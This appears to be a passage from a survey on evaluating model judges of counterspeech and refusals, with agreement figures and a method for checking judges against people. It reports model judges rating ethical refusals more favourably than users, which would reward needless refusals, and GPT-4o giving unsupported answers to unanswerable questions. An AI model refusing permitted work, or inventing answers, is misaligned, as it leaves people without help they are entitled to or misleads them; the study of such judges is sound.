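The study that comes closest to testing judges on tone is about counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful messages. Counterspeech differs from refusal in that it argues with a message rather than declining a request, but raters of both must decide whether a reply is suitable and whether it is needlessly aggressive.

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 openly available models, each with three kinds of instructions. The models scored up to 1,400 human-written replies that experts had already scored, and compared pairs of replies to the same hateful message. The table gives the highest kappa between any model and the experts, and the highest between OLMo 2 32B, one of the better models, and any other model.

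| Quality | With experts, single scores | With experts, pairs | Between models, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.191 | 0.245 | 0.764 |
| Relevance | 0.096 | 0.174 | 0.746 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.106 | 0.159 | 0.565 |
| Suitability | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.746 |

No model got beyond "fair" agreement with the experts on any quality, and for suitability none did clearly better than chance on these pairs or on single scores. Four models gave every reply a 1 in nearly all their tests. Asking the models to compare replies didn't reliably help. Qwen 2.5 72B, the model with the highest agreement on coherence, did better when the researchers worked out its preferences from its single scores (0.353) than when it compared the replies directly (0.245).

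These figures don't show that every model judge would fail on tone. Alali and colleagues left out proprietary models, and stronger models have appeared since. The experts scored each reply separately, so the researchers inferred pairwise preferences from those scores, and about half of the pairs were ties. The researchers also don't report in the main text how well the experts agreed with each other. Without that figure, it is hard to interpret a model's 0.035 on suitability, which would be close to expert agreement of 0.10 but far below agreement of 0.70.

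The most direct comparison for refusals uses votes from Chatbot Arena. In a second 2025 paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge responses that users had already voted on. Both models judged ethical refusals significantly more favourably than the users had, but showed no such gap for technical refusals. The models aren't necessarily wrong, since a user may vote against a justified refusal. But a developer who replaced users with these models would reward ethical refusals more, including any needless ones the models rated highly.

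### When judges agree only with each other

An evaluator without human ratings can use several models as judges, but agreement among them may not be enough reason to trust them. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three models labelled translations and summaries of sensitive material. Their Fleiss' kappa was about 0.98 for whether a response was a refusal and 0.75 to 0.80 for whether it contained a disclaimer. They agreed only coarsely on quality, and the researchers dropped that item.

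The order fits the other evidence, but agreement between models can't show that their ratings are right. In the counterspeech study, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B had an agreement of 0.764 with each other on coherence, while OLMo's agreement with the experts was only 0.214 under the same instructions. Models may share a preference that experts don't have, and a panel of such models would agree on the wrong ratings.

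Disagreement is more informative, because it means at least one judge is wrong or is using a different standard. The four models that checked questions for Muhamed and colleagues had an average kappa of only 0.19 on the single-document part, with pairs ranging from 0.06 to 0.44. On the multi-document part, pairs ranged from 0.12 to 0.23, excluding Nova-Pro, for which the researchers couldn't calculate a kappa because it approved nearly everything. These models were judging test questions, not refusals, and the kappas understate how much they agreed because approvals were so common.

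Muhamed and colleagues kept a question only if all four models approved it, which is a sensible way to use judges that disagree. Their human expert then accepted most of a sample of the approved questions. The expert's check didn't include rejected questions, so it can't show how many good ones the models threw out.

### How one correlation hides a failure on refusals

Suppose people and a model judge both score 200 responses from 1 to 5. Of these, 190 are answers to answerable questions. People's scores for them are spread evenly from 1 to 5, and the judge gives each answer the same score as people did. The other ten are responses to unanswerable questions. People give five honest refusals a 5 and five invented answers a 1, and the judge reverses these scores.

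| Share of unanswerable questions | Correlation on answerable questions | Correlation on unanswerable questions | Overall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.33 |

In the first row, the judge rates every invented answer above every honest refusal, yet its overall correlation of 0.81 would look excellent in most papers. The correlation is lower in the second row only because more of the questions are of the kind the judge gets wrong.

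Real judges can fail in a similar but milder way. In *MTRAG*, GPT-4o answered about 80 percent of the 55 unanswerable questions without support, yet the four-judge measure that best matched human preferences gave it an average of 0.66 out of 1 on those questions. If its refusals scored as well as the reference responses did (0.89), the unsupported answers averaged about 0.60. The judges were given the reference response, which usually declined to answer. Under the *MTRAG* rule that gives unsupported answers to these questions a 0, GPT-4o's average fell to 0.20.

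### How to check a judge against people

The test is whether the judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. An evaluator could run it as follows:

1. Sample responses separately from each of the four cases: answerable and unanswerable questions, answered and declined. A random sample may contain hardly any refusals.
2. Leave out any response used to write the judge's instructions. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 25 worked examples, none of which were in the 100 responses they used to check it.
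3. Have at least three people rate every response without seeing the judge's scores.
4. For each item and each case, calculate the agreement between every pair of people and between the judge and each person, using the same statistic. Comparing the judge with the majority while comparing people only with each other favours the judge, because a majority is less erratic than one rater.
5. Put a confidence interval around the difference between the two figures, by resampling the responses many times and recalculating it. If several responses come from one conversation, resample whole conversations.
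6. Read the cases where the judge and most people differ, and check whether the errors go in one direction.

Fifty responses per case is a bare minimum, since the interval for Howard's panel was 17 percentage points wide. With 180 of 200 right, the interval would narrow to 85 to 93 percent.

Separate results for each item will often support using a judge for some items but not others. A judge might be good enough to detect refusals and check whether they give a reason, but not to score their politeness. A judge can also match human agreement only because that agreement is low. The two students who rated PsychoSafe's refusals for psychological grounding had a kappa of 0.20, so a judge that reached 0.20 with each of them would match human agreement, but its scores would be weak evidence about the refusals. For such items, the evaluator should first improve the human ratings, or compare the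 judge with the average of many raters.

Agreement in ranking isn't enough if the scores themselves matter. Sunkavalli's judges all had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with human essay scores, but the harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points out of 1,000. Averaging several scores from the same judge made the results steadier but not more accurate. Adjusting the scores using 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the removable error. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five changes between versions, so chatbot evaluators could keep a similar set of responses and rescore it whenever the judge changes.

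An evaluator can also use people to correct a judge's totals. Howard's panel called 25 responses refusals, and most human raters agreed on 20 of them. If the panel found 300 refusals among 1,000 similar responses, the best estimate would be that 240 of the 300 were refusals. With only 25 labels checked, the real number could be anywhere from about 183 to 273, and the panel may have missed some refusals among the other 700 responses. Checking more of the panel's labels would narrow the range with a fraction of the work of rating all 1,000 responses by hand.

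People need to check a random sample of the judge's high-confidence labels as well as its low-confidence cases. Checking only the low-confidence cases would save more work but miss confident errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found such errors, including on pairs of answers designed to mislead a judge through their style, and warns against letting any automated judge decide consequential matters alone.
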